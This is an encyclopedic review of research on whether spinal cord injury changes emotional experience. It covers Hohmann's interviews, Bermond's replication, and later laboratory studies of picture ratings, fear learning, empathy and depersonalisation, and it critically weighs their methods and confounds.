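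The two sides also disagree about why people differ. In the feedback experiments, posing an expression changes some people's feelings but not others', and this difference is stable across situations. Laird and Lacasse infer that about half of people base their feelings on bodily cues and the other half on situational ones. Reisenzein and Stephan find this as hard to believe as the idea that half of humanity sees an inverted colour spectrum. A less drastic reading, based on interoceptive inference, is that everyone uses both kinds of cue but people differ in how much weight they give to the body. On either reading, two people with identical neck injuries could truthfully give opposite answers when asked whether their feelings have changed.

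## Reported emotional intensity after spinal cord injury

Researchers have been asking people with spinal cord injuries about their emotions for more than sixty years. Some say their feelings have faded since the injury, some notice no change, and some feel more strongly than before. Some of this disagreement comes from how the researchers asked, so interpreting a result requires knowing how the study was designed.

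In the earliest well-known case, published in 1921, the New York neurologist Charles Dana described a woman who had broken her neck in a fall from a horse. She could neither move nor feel anything below the neck, and she lived for about a year. During that time Dana saw grief, joy, displeasure and affection in her, and no change of character. The case supported Cannon's view, but it is weak evidence about intensity. Dana did not question her systematically, and the face and voice survive a neck injury, so he would have seen tears and smiles even if the feelings behind them had weakened.

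In 1959 J. W. McKelligott, a doctoral student in Los Angeles, interviewed patients with spinal cord injuries at different levels. Few reported any change in their emotions, but he suspected they weren't being open with him. George Hohmann, the staff psychologist on the spinal injury service of a veterans' hospital in Long Beach, California, was himself paraplegic. He and the head of the service, Ernest Bors, who had treated perhaps 2,000 such patients, already believed that high injuries weakened emotion. Bors said he had never seen a "full-blown" anger response in anyone with a complete neck injury. They decided that McKelligott's patients had probably held back, and Hohmann set out to do the interviews himself, as he recounts in *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings* (1966).

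### Hohmann's interviews

Hohmann interviewed 25 male veterans aged 27 to 47, between 2 and 17 years after their injuries (his abstract gives 26, but his text and tables give 25). Five men had injuries at each of five levels: neck, upper chest (T1 to T4), lower chest (T7 to T12), lumbar and sacral. All of them lived at home, had finished high school and had no serious psychiatric problems, and he knew them all. Their injuries appeared complete on examination, but three of the neck injuries can't have been complete, because those men could breathe and the nerves that drive the diaphragm leave the cord between C3 and C5.

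Hohmann asked each man to recall a notable emotional experience from before the injury and a comparable one since, and to compare the feelings. He asked about sexual excitement, fear, anger and grief, and directed the men's attention to their feelings rather than to the accompanying thoughts. Almost every man also mentioned that he now choked up or wept more easily at farewells, in church or at touching films. This matched Hohmann's own experience, so he added a fifth category, sentimentality.

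He then graded the answers. "I feel it less, I guess" counted as a decrease, and "I feel it a helluva lot less" counted as a great decrease. An outspoken man could therefore be graded as having lost more feeling than a reserved man who had lost just as much.

Fear had decreased in 18 of the 25 men, anger in 20 and sexual excitement in 24. Sentimentality had increased in 23. Asked for an overall comparison, 21 men said they felt less. Grief showed no pattern, and 11 men couldn't make the comparison, in many cases because they had felt no comparable grief before their grief over the injury. The decline in sexual excitement is the hardest to interpret, since the injury directly affects genital sensation and sexual function, regardless of any effect on emotion in general.

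The table shows how many of the five men at each level fell into each grade.

| Level of injury | Fear: greatly less / less / same or more | Anger: greatly less / less / same or more | Sexual excitement: greatly less / less / same or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neck | 4 / 1 / 0 | 2 / 3 / 0 | 4 / 1 / 0 |
| Upper chest | 3 / 2 / 0 | 1 / 4 / 0 | 4 / 1 / 0 |
| Lower chest | 1 / 3 / 1 | 2 / 2 / 1 | 1 / 4 / 0 |
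| Lumbar | 0 / 4 / 1 | 1 / 2 / 2 | 1 / 4 / 0 |
| Sacral | 0 / 0 / 5 | 0 / 3 / 2 | 0 / 4 / 1 |

Hohmann tested only whether decreases outnumbered increases, not whether the changes differed by level of injury. For fear, the difference between levels is large. Seven of the ten men injured at T4 or above reported a great loss, compared with one of the fifteen injured lower down. If injury level made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about twice in a thousand times. The split is also near the level of the sympathetic nerves to the heart, as expected from the anatomy. The trend across levels is much weaker for anger.

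The men's descriptions include details that the grades leave out. A man with an injury at C3 to C4 dropped a cigarette in bed when he was home alone and only just managed to put it out. He said he could have burned to death but didn't feel afraid. Another man with a neck injury said that he called himself afraid before a hard exam but no longer felt tense and shaky or had a hollow feeling in his stomach. A third, A. J., still shouted and swore at injustice, because people took advantage of him if he didn't. But his anger had lost its heat, and he called it "a mental kind of anger". Hohmann took this as support for his suspicion that Cannon's cats, too, had only been acting angry.

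Some of the reported decreases can't come from missing bodily signals. The men with lumbar and sacral injuries kept all or nearly all of their sympathetic outflow, yet four of the five lumbar men reported less fear and three of the five sacral men reported less anger. These four lumbar men said their fear was probably as intense as ever but ended sooner. One of them had a blowout at speed on a mountain road and was "plenty scared", but he calmed down as soon as he was safe, which used to take him two or three hours. The 18 men with "less fear" therefore include some whose fear was only shorter. The three sacral men who reported more fear all talked about falling, and two of them walked on crutches and the third on an artificial leg.

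The increase in sentimentality doesn't depend on the level of the injury either. Hohmann suggested it might reflect a mild, lasting depression, or a greater awareness of tender feelings that came with adjusting to the injury. In both cases, the increase would result from living with the injury rather than from losing bodily signals.

### Studies from 1975 to 1989

Jasnos and Hakmiller came closest to confirming Hohmann's findings. In 1975 they asked 24 patients, with injuries from C5 to L1, to describe their most intense experience of anger, irritation or fear since the injury. They also asked what the patients thought and felt about slides of attractive women, clothed or nude, and of injured women. Thirteen psychology undergraduates rated all the answers for arousal and discomfort without knowing who had which injury. Patients with neck injuries scored lower than the others on arousal, but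 only for the slides of attractive women.

Bermond, Nieuwenhuyse and colleagues (1991), in *Spinal Cord Lesions, Peripheral Feedback, and Intensities of Emotional Feelings*, dispute that this result shows weaker feeling. They argue that the judges would rate anyone who described fewer bodily sensations as less aroused, and people with neck injuries have fewer to describe. This can't be the whole explanation, because it also predicts lower scores for anger and fear, which the study didn't find. Their other objections concern sex and fit the result better. The instructions asked patients to imagine being alone with a sexually available woman, which means something different to a man who can't move his limbs. All the neck-injured patients were also living in hospital, on average nine years after their injuries, compared with only 37.5 percent of the other patients, whose injuries were about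 three years old.

Lowe and Carroll (1985) found no change in reported emotional intensity after spinal cord injury. They asked 29 patients, 16 of them with neck injuries, to imagine situations involving affection, anger, enjoyment, excitement, fear, grief, guilt and hate, and to rate how strongly they would have reacted recently and before the injury. The patients with neck injuries rated their reactions no lower than patients injured further down the spine did. Imagined reactions are a weak test, though, because a person can rate how frightening a situation is from general knowledge without feeling any fear.

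Unlike the earlier interview studies, Chwalisz, Diener and Gallagher (1988) compared people with spinal cord injuries with two control groups, people with other disabilities and people with none. The disabled controls matter because they share many of the frustrations of life with a disability but still receive signals from the body. Most of the people with spinal cord injuries reported strong emotions, and some reported stronger ones than before their injury. Moro and colleagues note in their 2023 review that greater awareness of the heart was associated with more intense fear and sadness in this study. Bodily arousal might therefore strengthen an emotion without being necessary for it.

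In *Patterns of Imagery in Various Emotions*, Metcalf (1989) asked 20 men who had been injured within the previous six months, and 20 university students of the same ages, what images arose when they brought 24 emotions to mind. The groups differed clearly in only one category of imagery, how far attention turned inward. He concluded that losing autonomic feedback doesn't necessarily affect the ability to experience emotion. But his questionnaire recorded what the images contained, and a weaker fear could evoke the same images, so emotions may still have become less intense.

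### Bermond's separation of bodily and mental feeling

Bob Bermond's group in the Netherlands made the most careful attempt to repeat Hohmann's study. They recruited 37 people who had been living with complete or partial spinal cord injuries for one to nine years. Trained assistants without disabilities interviewed the patients at home. The researchers had told the assistants about theories that place emotion in the brain or in the body, and had stressed that both kinds were equally valid.

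In the morning, patients described an episode of fear and one of anger from after the injury, and after lunch they described matching episodes from before it. Two episodes matched only if they had similar causes and the patient had as much at stake in both. Of the 37 patients, 23 could find such a pair for fear and 32 for anger.

For each episode, patients marked the statements on a list that applied. Somatic statements described bodily feelings, such as shaky hands or a rush of blood. Mental statements described judgements and urges, such as a sense of having no control or a wish for comfort. Each patient received separate somatic and mental scores, before and after the injury.

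| Emotion and component | Mean score before injury | Mean score after injury | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear, mental | 10.8 | 13.1 | Significant rise |
| Fear, somatic | 7.6 | 7.6 | None |
| Anger, mental | 14.8 | 16.7 | Rise, but not significant |
| Anger, somatic | 4.7 | 4.8 | None |

People with lower injuries reported more somatic (bodily) fear after the injury, with a correlation of 0.50 between somatic fear and lesion level. The change in somatic fear since the injury correlated with level at 0.40, with larger losses in people with higher injuries. Mental fear didn't correlate significantly with level. For anger, the only significant correlation was between somatic feeling and how much movement the person still had.

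Bermond and colleagues concluded that a high injury can weaken the bodily component of an emotion without weakening the mental one. This counts against the idea that the mental component depends on bodily feedback for its strength. But with 23 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.41 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of injury level on mental fear. The score also counts the statements a person accepted, so a milder fear might receive the same score.

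The patients also rated directly how their emotions had changed, using 20 scales that covered the intensity, speed of onset, duration and frequency of fear, anger, joy, grief and sentimentality. The average moved towards more emotion on 18 scales, significantly on nine. For the intensity of fear, 19 people reported no change, 12 an increase and 5 a decrease. The 14 people with neck injuries answered similarly, with significant increases for grief and sentimentality and no significant decrease on any scale. The researchers put the odds of such a one-sided result in the whole group at 2 in 10,000. This figure overstates the evidence, because the same people filled in all the scales and a generally tearful person would have scored higher on several. Still, a widespread loss of feeling should have been visible on at least some of the scales.

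They also checked a claim in Hohmann's paper that some patients pretend to have emotions they don't feel. Patients reported a change in how often they pretended in only about one in six answers, with as many increases as decreases.

### Later comparisons with other groups

*Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing* (Lucci, Sablone and Nista, 2016) cites a 1994 study by Montoya and Schandry, which found that people with spinal cord injuries sensed their heartbeats less accurately and reported less intense emotions than healthy controls. Lucci and colleagues warn that depression, chronic pain and the trauma itself could each alter emotion. They suggest a control group of patients who have had another serious loss, such as the removal of a breast or the prostate.

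In 2004 Cobos and colleagues in Spain asked both injured and uninjured people to compare their past and present feelings. The uninjured people's answers showed how much feelings seem to change with time alone. The study found no general decline in emotional intensity after injury. In 2002 the same group had found that injured and uninjured people rated emotional pictures similarly.

*Examining the effect of spinal cord injury on emotional awareness* (Deady, North and colleagues, 2010) compared 24 people with complete injuries at C6 with 20 people who had orthopaedic injuries and 20 young adults. The spinal patients were chosen because James's theory predicts a large loss of feeling after such injuries. They said that they expressed emotion more than they had before the injury, and their emotional awareness didn't differ from that of the orthopaedic patients. Expressing emotion isn't the same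 as feeling it strongly, as A. J.'s shouting showed, so this is weaker evidence against Hohmann than a direct measure of intensity would be.

### Who asked the questions

Some of McKelligott's patients told him that nothing had changed emotionally, but later told Hohmann that a great deal had. When Hohmann pointed out the contradiction, they said that he was "one of us" and would understand, whereas they hadn't wanted McKelligott to think them odd. Some admitted that they had given McKelligott false information.

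Bermond and colleagues reply that none of their interviewers sensed any such reluctance, and that patients in the late 1950s had much bleaker prospects. An interviewer's impression is poor evidence, because a patient who is hiding something will try not to let it show. The patients' own reports are better evidence against reluctance. Someone afraid of seeming odd would play down any change, yet these patients told strangers that they now wept and grieved more.

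Hohmann's closeness to his patients could also have distorted the answers in the other direction. He expected a loss, knew each man's lesion level, asked the questions and apparently graded the replies himself. Men who admired him may have sensed which answer he wanted. He did record a rise in sentimentality, which did not fit a general loss, but that too agreed with his own experience.

After their study, Bermond and colleagues explained its purpose to the patients and mentioned that most theories give bodily feedback a role in emotional intensity. About a fifth of the patients then changed their minds about their own emotions. The researchers see this as a sign of how easily Hohmann could have influenced his patients. It also weakens their own results, since patients who changed their minds after a short explanation may not have had a settled view before.

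The psychiatrist Peter Tyrer asked healthy volunteers whether they judged their fear by their bodies or by their thoughts, and then gave them drugs that mimic adrenaline. Only those who went by their bodies reacted to the drugs. This fits Laird and Lacasse's view that some people rely on bodily cues more than others. Hearing the theory that emotion depends on bodily feedback might lead a person with a spinal cord injury to consult their body for the first time.

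### What counts as a comparable episode

Hohmann asked for a particularly notable experience from before the injury but only a comparable one since. That difference alone can make emotion seem to fade. For example, a man might have had 20 frights before his injury, spread evenly in strength from 0.5 to 10 on a ten-point scale, and frights from the same range since, so his capacity for fear hasn't changed. If he picks his worst fright from before the injury, a car crash rated 10, the apparent change in his fear depends on how he picks the later one.

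| How he picks the later fright | Its average strength | Apparent fall from 10 | Chance that fear seems to have decreased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of 20 later frights | 5.25 | 4.75 | 19 in 20 |
| One from the stronger half of the 20 | 7.75 | 2.25 | 9 in 10 |
| The strongest of 20 | 10 | 0 | None |
| The strongest of only 5 | 8.75 | 1.25 | 3 in 4 |

If 25 such men each picked a later fright from the stronger half, 22 or 23 of them would report a decrease even though none had changed. Hohmann found that 18 men reported a decrease in fear and 20 in anger, so the bias is large enough to produce his totals.

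It explains the effect of level less well, because it should affect men with sacral injuries too, and none of them reported less fear. Level could still matter by limiting the episodes a man has to choose from, as the last row of the table suggests. A man paralysed from the neck down seldom drives or gets into fights, so he has fewer strong episodes, and the strongest of a few will usually be weaker than the strongest of many. Requiring episodes to match in cause and personal stake, as Bermond's group did, largely solves this problem, but it meant losing the 14 patients who couldn't find a matching pair for fear.

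Their method has its own bias, in the opposite direction. The researchers scored a "don't know" answer as if the statement did not apply. People remember less about older events, so the episodes from before the injury would get more "don't know" answers and lower scores. The average mental fear score was 10.8 for the older episodes and 13.1 for the recent ones. Patients who had felt equal fear both times could produce a gap of that size by answering "don't know" to two or three statements that were true of the older episode. The patients also described the older episodes in the afternoon of a day that some of them found exhausting. Forgetting and fatigue could therefore explain some or all of the rise in mental fear. The same bias could hide a real fall in somatic fear by making the earlier scores too low.

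### Ageing and phantom sensations

Most of the men in Hohmann's study were injured in their twenties and interviewed in their thirties or forties. Some of the change they described sounds like growing up. Three of the five men with upper-chest injuries thought they had become more mature and better at controlling their anger, and a fourth was more cautious because he could no longer defend himself.

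Ageing can't explain why higher injuries went with a greater loss of emotional intensity. The men with neck injuries had lived with them for six years on average, and the men with sacral injuries for about twelve. If ageing had caused the decline, the sacral group should have declined more. These differences between injury levels are the strongest part of Hohmann's evidence. Of the explanations his critics offer, only Hohmann's own expectations and the narrower lives of people with high injuries easily account for them.

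Phantom sensations make the bodily scores harder to interpret. Bermond's patients described emotional feelings in parts of the body where their injuries should have left them with no sensation, and two rehabilitation doctors independently told the researchers that this was common. The researchers add that reflexes below the injury, freed from the brain's control, can cause stronger sensations in the parts that still feel. They think these two effects explain why somatic scores didn't fall on average. If they are right, a questionnaire about bodily feelings doesn't measure how much feedback reaches the brain. A person might report a knotted stomach because the brain still expects one, as theories of interoceptive inference would allow.

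Bermond and colleagues also argue that Hohmann must have steered his patients, because none of them mentioned phantom or heightened sensations. That premise isn't quite accurate, since two of his men with lower-chest injuries described new erogenous zones in the middle of the back, just above the point where feeling stopped.

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. The man with the C3 to C4 injury told Hohmann that he now got "thinking mad, not shaking mad". Bermond's group took this to mean that he had lost the bodily part of anger and kept the mental part, which is also what they found for fear in people with high injuries. But A. J. said that his anger had lost its heat, and he plainly meant that he felt less. Bermond's lists of judgements and urges would hardly measure that loss. The disagreement is partly over what counts as intensity. A high injury often reduces intensity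 if that includes the felt bodily part of an emotion, but these studies give little sign that it reduces how strongly a person judges, worries and wants to act.

### How later writers report the studies

By 1991 Bermond and colleagues were already complaining that textbooks cited Hohmann and left out the studies that contradicted him, and the practice continued. The caption to Macmillan's *Losing Emotion*, a figure in a neuroscience textbook, states as fact that spinal cord injury "blunts the emotional experience", with the greatest loss after high injuries, and credits a 1995 textbook. In 2010 Deady and colleagues still called this the prevailing view, although many studies had found no such loss.

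Moro and colleagues describe Bermond's result inconsistently. In their results they cite his study as documenting reduced emotional reactions, but in their discussion they list it among the studies that conflict with earlier reports of reduced arousal. The discussion is correct, since mental fear rose and the average somatic scores didn't change. The mistake probably comes from his finding that people with higher injuries reported less bodily fear, which is easy to misread as a loss across the whole group.

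*Breathing-driven prefrontal oscillations regulate maintenance of conditioned-fear evoked freezing independently of initiation* (2021) summarizes the human studies more fairly, describing them as mixed and noting that some found no clear change.

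## Emotional reactions measured in the laboratory after spinal cord injury

Hohmann, Bermond and most of the other interviewers relied on people's memories of feelings from years earlier. In laboratory experiments, researchers avoid this problem by showing the same photograph, or giving the same painful shock, to people with and without a spinal cord injury and recording their reactions at the time. They can also detect reactions that the person hasn't noticed, such as a brief change in heart rate.

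The method has its own limitations. A photograph of a snarling dog is much less frightening than the dog. The two groups being compared also differ in many ways besides the injury, including how much pain they are in and which drugs they take.

Laboratory tests of emotion measure four things. The simplest measure is people's ratings of how pleasant or arousing a picture is. Researchers also record bodily reactions, mainly heart rate and skin conductance, which rises when the sweat glands become active. To test recognition, researchers ask people to name an emotion in someone else's face or in themselves. To test emotional learning, they repeatedly present a harmless thing, such as a face, before something unpleasant and check whether people start to react to the harmless thing.

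A spinal cord injury can change one part of an emotional reaction and leave the others intact. After a complete injury in the neck, a person's palms can stay dry at the sight of a gruesome picture, however horrified the person is. Ratings can also mislead, because people can base them on general knowledge instead of what they feel, as they could in Lowe and Carroll's study of imagined situations.

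### Ratings of pictures, and the heart's response

Many of these studies use the International Affective Picture System, a collection of photographs with average ratings of how pleasant and arousing people find each one. In *Revisiting the James versus Cannon debate on emotion*, Prieto Sánchez, Cobos and colleagues (2002) tried the method on 78 students, then showed pictures to 19 people with spinal cord injuries and 19 uninjured people of the same sex, age and education. The two groups gave similar ratings of pleasantness and arousal. In both groups, the heart slowed more for unpleasant pictures than for pleasant ones.

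The heart-rate result is weaker evidence against James than it looks. This brief slowing comes mainly through the vagus nerve, so James and Cannon would both have expected it to survive the injury. The ratings are a better test of James's theory, which predicts that people who have lost much of their bodily response will find the pictures less arousing.

In 2005 Mack, Birbaumer and colleagues added endurance athletes as a comparison group. Athletes at rest have low sympathetic activity, as people with high neck injuries do, but they can move and feel normally. They should respond like the patients if low sympathetic activity weakens emotion, and like everyone else if paralysis or life with a disability weakens it.

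The athletes and the patients both tended to rate pleasant pictures as less pleasant, and unpleasant ones as less unpleasant, than the ordinary controls did. Skin conductance responses were smaller in the athletes than in the controls and absent in the patients, and the heart slowed more in both groups than in the controls. Mack and colleagues concluded that feedback from sympathetic activity contributes to emotion.

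That conclusion is plausible, but the study was exploratory and some of its results don't fit. The three groups didn't differ in how arousing they found the pictures, although theories that tie emotional intensity to bodily feedback predict a loss most clearly in arousal. The groups' electrical brain responses to the pictures were also similar. Endurance athletes may differ from other people in mood or temperament as well as in sympathetic activity, and this could have affected their ratings.

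### Learning which face predicts a shock

Nicotra, Critchley and colleagues (2006), in *Emotional and autonomic consequences of spinal cord injury*, scanned seven patients and seven controls in what they believed was the first functional MRI study of emotion in people with spinal cord injuries. The patients' injuries lay between C4 and T5, and three were complete. One patient had an inflammation of the cord and could move fairly normally.

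In the scanner, participants repeatedly saw four angry faces and pressed a button to say whether each was male or female. One face came with a painful electric shock to the arm or shoulder half the time, while another face of the same sex never did. The researchers put the electrode where each patient had normal feeling. Because the face paired with the shock often appeared without it, they could compare the response to threat alone with the response to the safe face.

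All the participants worked out which face meant a shock. In the controls, the heart slowed and the blood vessels in the finger narrowed more for the dangerous face than for the safe one. The patients' hearts slowed more than the controls' did when the shock came. But only one of the seven patients had a heart response that differed between the two faces, and none had a clear blood-vessel response to the dangerous face.

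The loss of sympathetic control can explain the missing blood-vessel response. It can't directly explain the missing heart response, because the patients' reactions to the shock showed that their vagus nerves worked. Most of them didn't react to the dangerous face, even though they knew which one it was. Nicotra and colleagues suggest that the injury had disturbed implicit emotional learning, which appears in a person's reactions rather than in what they can state. If they are right, interviews and picture ratings would not detect this loss.

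In both groups, the scans showed that the dangerous face activated the front of the insula, the nearby orbitofrontal cortex and the putamen, all of which respond to unpleasant events. The patients' response was weaker in several regions along the midline of the brain: the posterior cingulate cortex, part of the motor cingulate, and the subgenual cingulate with the neighbouring ventromedial prefrontal cortex. It was stronger in the dorsal anterior cingulate, in the periaqueductal grey (a brainstem area involved in pain and defence) and in areas that process faces.

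Nicotra and colleagues interpreted the stronger responses as a sign that the patients' pain system had become oversensitive. They linked the weaker subgenual response to a vulnerability to depression, because other researchers have found abnormalities in that region in people with mood disorders. Both interpretations infer a mental state from activity in a region with several functions. The subgenual cingulate is also involved in vagal control, so its weak response might be related to the missing change in heart rate rather than to mood. The team didn't measure how afraid the participants felt.

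An earlier finding makes a bodily explanation of the stronger cingulate response more likely. People with pure autonomic failure also show extra activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate under stress. They too lack the normal bodily response, but they haven't had a spinal injury or the paralysis that follows it. The brain may be sending stronger signals because the body doesn't respond. But Nicotra and colleagues think the stronger response in visual areas fits a psychological cause better, such as closer attention to threats.

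The experiment also provides preliminary evidence on whether signals from below an injury can affect emotion without the person feeling them. Four of the patients saw a third face paired with shocks to the leg, which they couldn't feel. Their brains and hearts didn't respond to the shocks, and they didn't learn to react to the face. The other three patients heard a burst of loud noise with that face, to make their session about as unpleasant as the controls'. But a brief shock to the skin is a small signal, and Nicotra and colleagues accept that a full bladder or an attack of autonomic dysreflexia might have an effect.

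### Sensing the heartbeat and naming a feeling

Montoya and Schandry (1994) found weaker emotions and poorer heartbeat perception in patients with complete spinal cord injuries between C5 and T4. Their study is one of the few to link the two measures. According to Lucci and colleagues, people who sensed their heartbeats more accurately also reported stronger emotional experience.

A modern follower of James would expect this correlation, but it doesn't establish that one causes the other. Losing feeling in the chest wall would make the heartbeat task harder even if the injury had no effect on emotion. If the researchers calculated the correlation across patients and controls together, any two things that differed between the groups would appear to be linked. Comparing patients with the same level of injury would be more convincing. Slovenko, Musienko and Sysoeva (2026), in *Conceptualizing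 the studies of time perception in spinal cord injury*, cite a 2022 conference report in which interoceptive sensitivity fell in proportion to the level of injury. That fits the anatomy, but it doesn't show whether emotion also declines.

In 2015 the Italian neurologist Francesca Pistoia and her colleagues tested emotion recognition in people who had injured their spinal cords within the previous year. The patients recognised emotions in other people's faces as well as healthy controls did, but had more difficulty judging their own emotions in response to scenes that usually evoke fear or anger. Their ratings of how strong their emotions were still matched the controls'.

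Pistoia's group took this as evidence that people use signals from the body to identify what they feel. Schachter and Singer proposed the opposite, that arousal sets the strength of an emotion but not its kind. But participants had to choose from a fixed set of emotions, and there is no correct answer against which to check a person's own feelings, so an unusual answer is not necessarily a mistake. For example, a man who broke his neck in a crash six months ago may truthfully report sadness at a violent scene where most people report fear.

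Lucci and colleagues raise further problems with the study. The study's researchers didn't record heart rate, sweating or facial muscle activity, so they couldn't tie the unusual answers to a missing bodily response. Autonomic problems also vary greatly between patients. Pain and mood disorders can each change how people process emotion, and the two occur together in about a third of people with spinal cord injuries. Deady and colleagues' comparison with orthopaedic patients is a useful check because it found no difference in emotional awareness, a skill close to the one Pistoia tested.

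### Emotion and attention

Emotional information can interfere with a task. For example, people take longer to classify the word "happy" when it appears across a frightened face, because the face suggests a different answer. Pecchinenda, Gonzalez Pizzio and colleagues (2022), in *The role of arousal and motivation in emotional conflict resolution*, argue that moment-to-moment changes in bodily arousal help the brain resolve such conflicts. If so, people with injuries at T6 or above should handle them differently from people with lower injuries. Pecchinenda and colleagues also suggest that high injuries may weaken the usual effect of emotion on long-term memory, because less of the body's adrenaline-type signalling survives.

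The article proposes experiments but reports none of its own, and it notes that nobody had explicitly tested the idea in people with spinal cord injuries. It also starts from the claim that emotional experience is markedly reduced after injury, which the picture ratings don't support.

The closest experiment used a conflict task with no emotional content. In 2026 Sritharan, Diana and colleagues, in *Altered insula modulation during salience processing in chronic spinal cord injury*, asked 26 people with spinal cord injuries and 26 without to report which way an arrow pointed while ignoring the symbols on either side. The injured group answered correctly 96.1 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the controls. The gap was clearest when the neighbouring symbols were plain squares, which should have been easy to ignore.

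In the scanner, the left insula of the uninjured people was more active when the neighbouring arrows pointed the opposite way from the target than when squares surrounded it. The injured group showed the reverse pattern. The size of the difference in insula activity correlated with accuracy in the uninjured group but not in the injured group.

The insula maps the body but also helps to pick out what deserves attention, so an unusual insula response after a spinal injury may have nothing to do with emotion. The same caution applies to the cingulate. *Lower-Limb Sensorimotor Deprivation-Related Brain Activation* compared 11 people with complete paraplegia with 13 controls while they imagined tapping a hand or foot. The controls had stronger responses in the anterior cingulate, although the task had nothing to do with fear. Nicotra's team compared a dangerous face with a safe one, which rules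 out differences that affect both faces equally, but not a difference in how the patients attended to whatever mattered most.

### Empathy

According to several theories, people understand someone else's pain partly by simulating it in their own body. If so, a person who has lost much of the connection to their body might feel less empathy for others. Researchers have tested this three times in recent years, with contradictory results.

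Guadagni, Sarà and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive and Emotional Empathy in Individuals with Spinal Cord Injury*, studied 20 patients, 18 of them with neck injuries, and 20 matched controls. Participants looked at photographs of people in pleasant, neutral and unpleasant situations. They judged each scene, then said how strong an emotion they felt about the person in it and how calm or aroused the scene made them feel.

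The patients felt as much for the people in the pictures as the controls did, and reported as much arousal. This is the study's most important finding, because it suggests that felt arousal can stay normal when the body's arousal is reduced. The patients also described themselves as better at taking other people's points of view. They did worse only at recognising neutral scenes as neutral, getting about 8 of 20 right against the controls' 11. Guadagni and colleagues suggest that the patients reason about other people's feelings instead of simulating them, but the task is weak evidence for this because healthy people were right only about half the time.

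They also found that the longer patients had been injured, the less empathy they felt for people in pleasant scenes. Interoceptive inference predicts that this loss will deepen with time if the brain slowly learns that the body is sending few signals. But some patients had been injured less than a month or two earlier and others 30 or 40 years earlier, so the correlation may just reflect the difference between people in the first months of a crisis and people long settled into their lives.

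Galli, Sebastianelli and colleagues (2025), in *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury*, found nearly the opposite with the same questionnaire. Their 15 patients, all with complete injuries at chest level, scored lower than 15 controls on taking other people's points of view and on concern for others. The patients also took longer to classify pictures of a needle touching a hand as painful (942 milliseconds, against 790 for controls), but were no slower with pictures of a cotton bud. Patients whose pain had been more unpleasant over the previous months reported less concern for others.

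Galli and colleagues attribute the conflict mainly to pain, which Guadagni's team hadn't measured. They may be right, but they had no pain-free patients for comparison, since all 15 of their patients had chronic pain. Concern was linked to pain over eight months but not to pain in the past week, and this was one of many correlations they tested. A slow answer to a picture of a needle might also mean that the person was dwelling on it.

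The loss of bodily feedback can't easily explain why the two studies conflict. If it reduced empathy, Guadagni's patients, whose injuries were mostly in the neck, should have been more affected than Galli's, who kept normal arm function and in many cases sympathetic control of the heart. Instead, Galli's patients were more affected. Most of Guadagni's patients had incomplete injuries, but this is a weak explanation for the difference, because the severity of their injuries had no detectable relation to their empathy scores.

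Scandola, Beccherle and colleagues (2024), in *Topographic mapping of the sensorimotor qualities of empathic reactivity*, used a better design. People with paraplegia and healthy controls watched virtual reality videos of a needle or a harmless object touching a hand or a foot. The patients could feel their own hands but not their feet. When the patients saw the foot as if it were their own, their facial muscles reacted less than the controls' did. Their reactions to the hand were normal.

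This difference can't come from a loss of control over the face, because the injury doesn't affect that control. Depression, drugs or a head injury should have weakened the reaction to the hand as well. The patients' own pain is harder to rule out, since nerve pain after paraplegia often seems to come from the legs, and the patients' facial reactions correlated with their pain. Their spoken reports and autonomic reactions were the same as the controls'. The injury seems to have weakened an automatic bodily mirroring of someone else's pain without reducing the sympathy people felt or reported.

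### Detachment from the body

Some of Hohmann's patients said they felt emotion in a more distant way. Depersonalisation is the psychiatric term for a persistent sense that one's body, thoughts or feelings are unreal or belong to someone else. In *The Sense of the Body in Individuals with Spinal Cord Injury*, Lenggenhager, Pazzaglia and colleagues (2012) gave a standard depersonalisation questionnaire to 30 patients with spinal cord injury and 16 healthy people. The patients averaged 41.1 points and the controls 22.8, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Both averages were well below 70, the usual threshold for a disorder.

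The individual answers suggest that the higher total reflects lost sensation more than a feeling of being unreal. Only three of the 28 questions clearly separated the groups. They asked whether parts of the body feel as if they don't belong to the person, whether the person has to touch themselves to be sure that their body exists, and whether they have lost sensations such as hunger and thirst. Someone who can't feel their legs may agree with all three simply to describe their condition. The groups didn't differ significantly on the questions about emotional numbness.

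With 28 questions, one or two differences should appear by chance. Only the difference on the question about parts of the body not belonging to the person remains significant after a strict correction for this. Scores on that question also rose with the level of injury, although the overall scores of people with paraplegia and tetraplegia didn't differ.

### Pain, mood, drugs and changes in the brain

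All these studies compare people with and without a spinal injury, so any other difference between the groups could produce the results. Pain is the best documented of these differences. In Sritharan's study, the patients rated their current pain at 2.7 out of 10 on average, compared with 0.3 for the controls, and also slept worse. Galli and colleagues cite an estimate that about 22 percent of people with spinal cord injuries have depression. Depression can flatten people's responses to pleasant things and make neutral things look gloomy.

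Researchers give too little attention to medication. Many people with spinal injuries take medicines for pain, muscle spasms or low mood that act on the brain. Guadagni's team checked that no controls took psychoactive drugs, but reported no such requirement for the patients.

A head injury is another possible cause, because the falls and road accidents that break necks also injure heads. Researchers usually exclude people with a recorded brain injury or visible damage on a scan, but a mild injury can leave no visible damage, and the person may not remember the blow or may never have mentioned it. A comparison group of orthopaedic patients helps only if their accidents were similarly violent.

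The brain also changes after the injury. Lenggenhager and colleagues found a sign of this in people with paraplegia who had normal feeling in their hands. In the rubber hand illusion, a researcher strokes a fake hand in view and the person's own hidden hand in time with it, until the fake hand seems to belong to the person. The patients felt the illusion as strongly as healthy people did but, unlike them, didn't then misjudge where their real hand was. The researchers think that the part of the brain serving the hand had expanded into the area that once served the legs. Changes like these result from losing signals, so they belong in a study of the injury, but they make it hard to tell whether an emotion has changed because signals are missing today or because years without them have altered the brain.

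Pecchinenda and colleagues review evidence that swings in blood pressure after high spinal cord injuries impair attention and slow thinking. One patient with a neck injury answered fewer sums and made more mistakes when their blood pressure dropped. A patient who is light-headed during a picture task may therefore give odd answers for reasons unrelated to emotion.

Pain, depression and sedating drugs would mostly make patients seem less emotional, so they cast much more doubt on findings of reduced feeling or empathy, such as Galli's and Montoya and Schandry's, than on findings that patients' ratings are normal. Normal ratings would be misleading only if something raised patients' emotions by about as much as the injury lowered them. This is possible, since many patients report becoming more tearful, but it would be a coincidence for it to happen in several separate samples.

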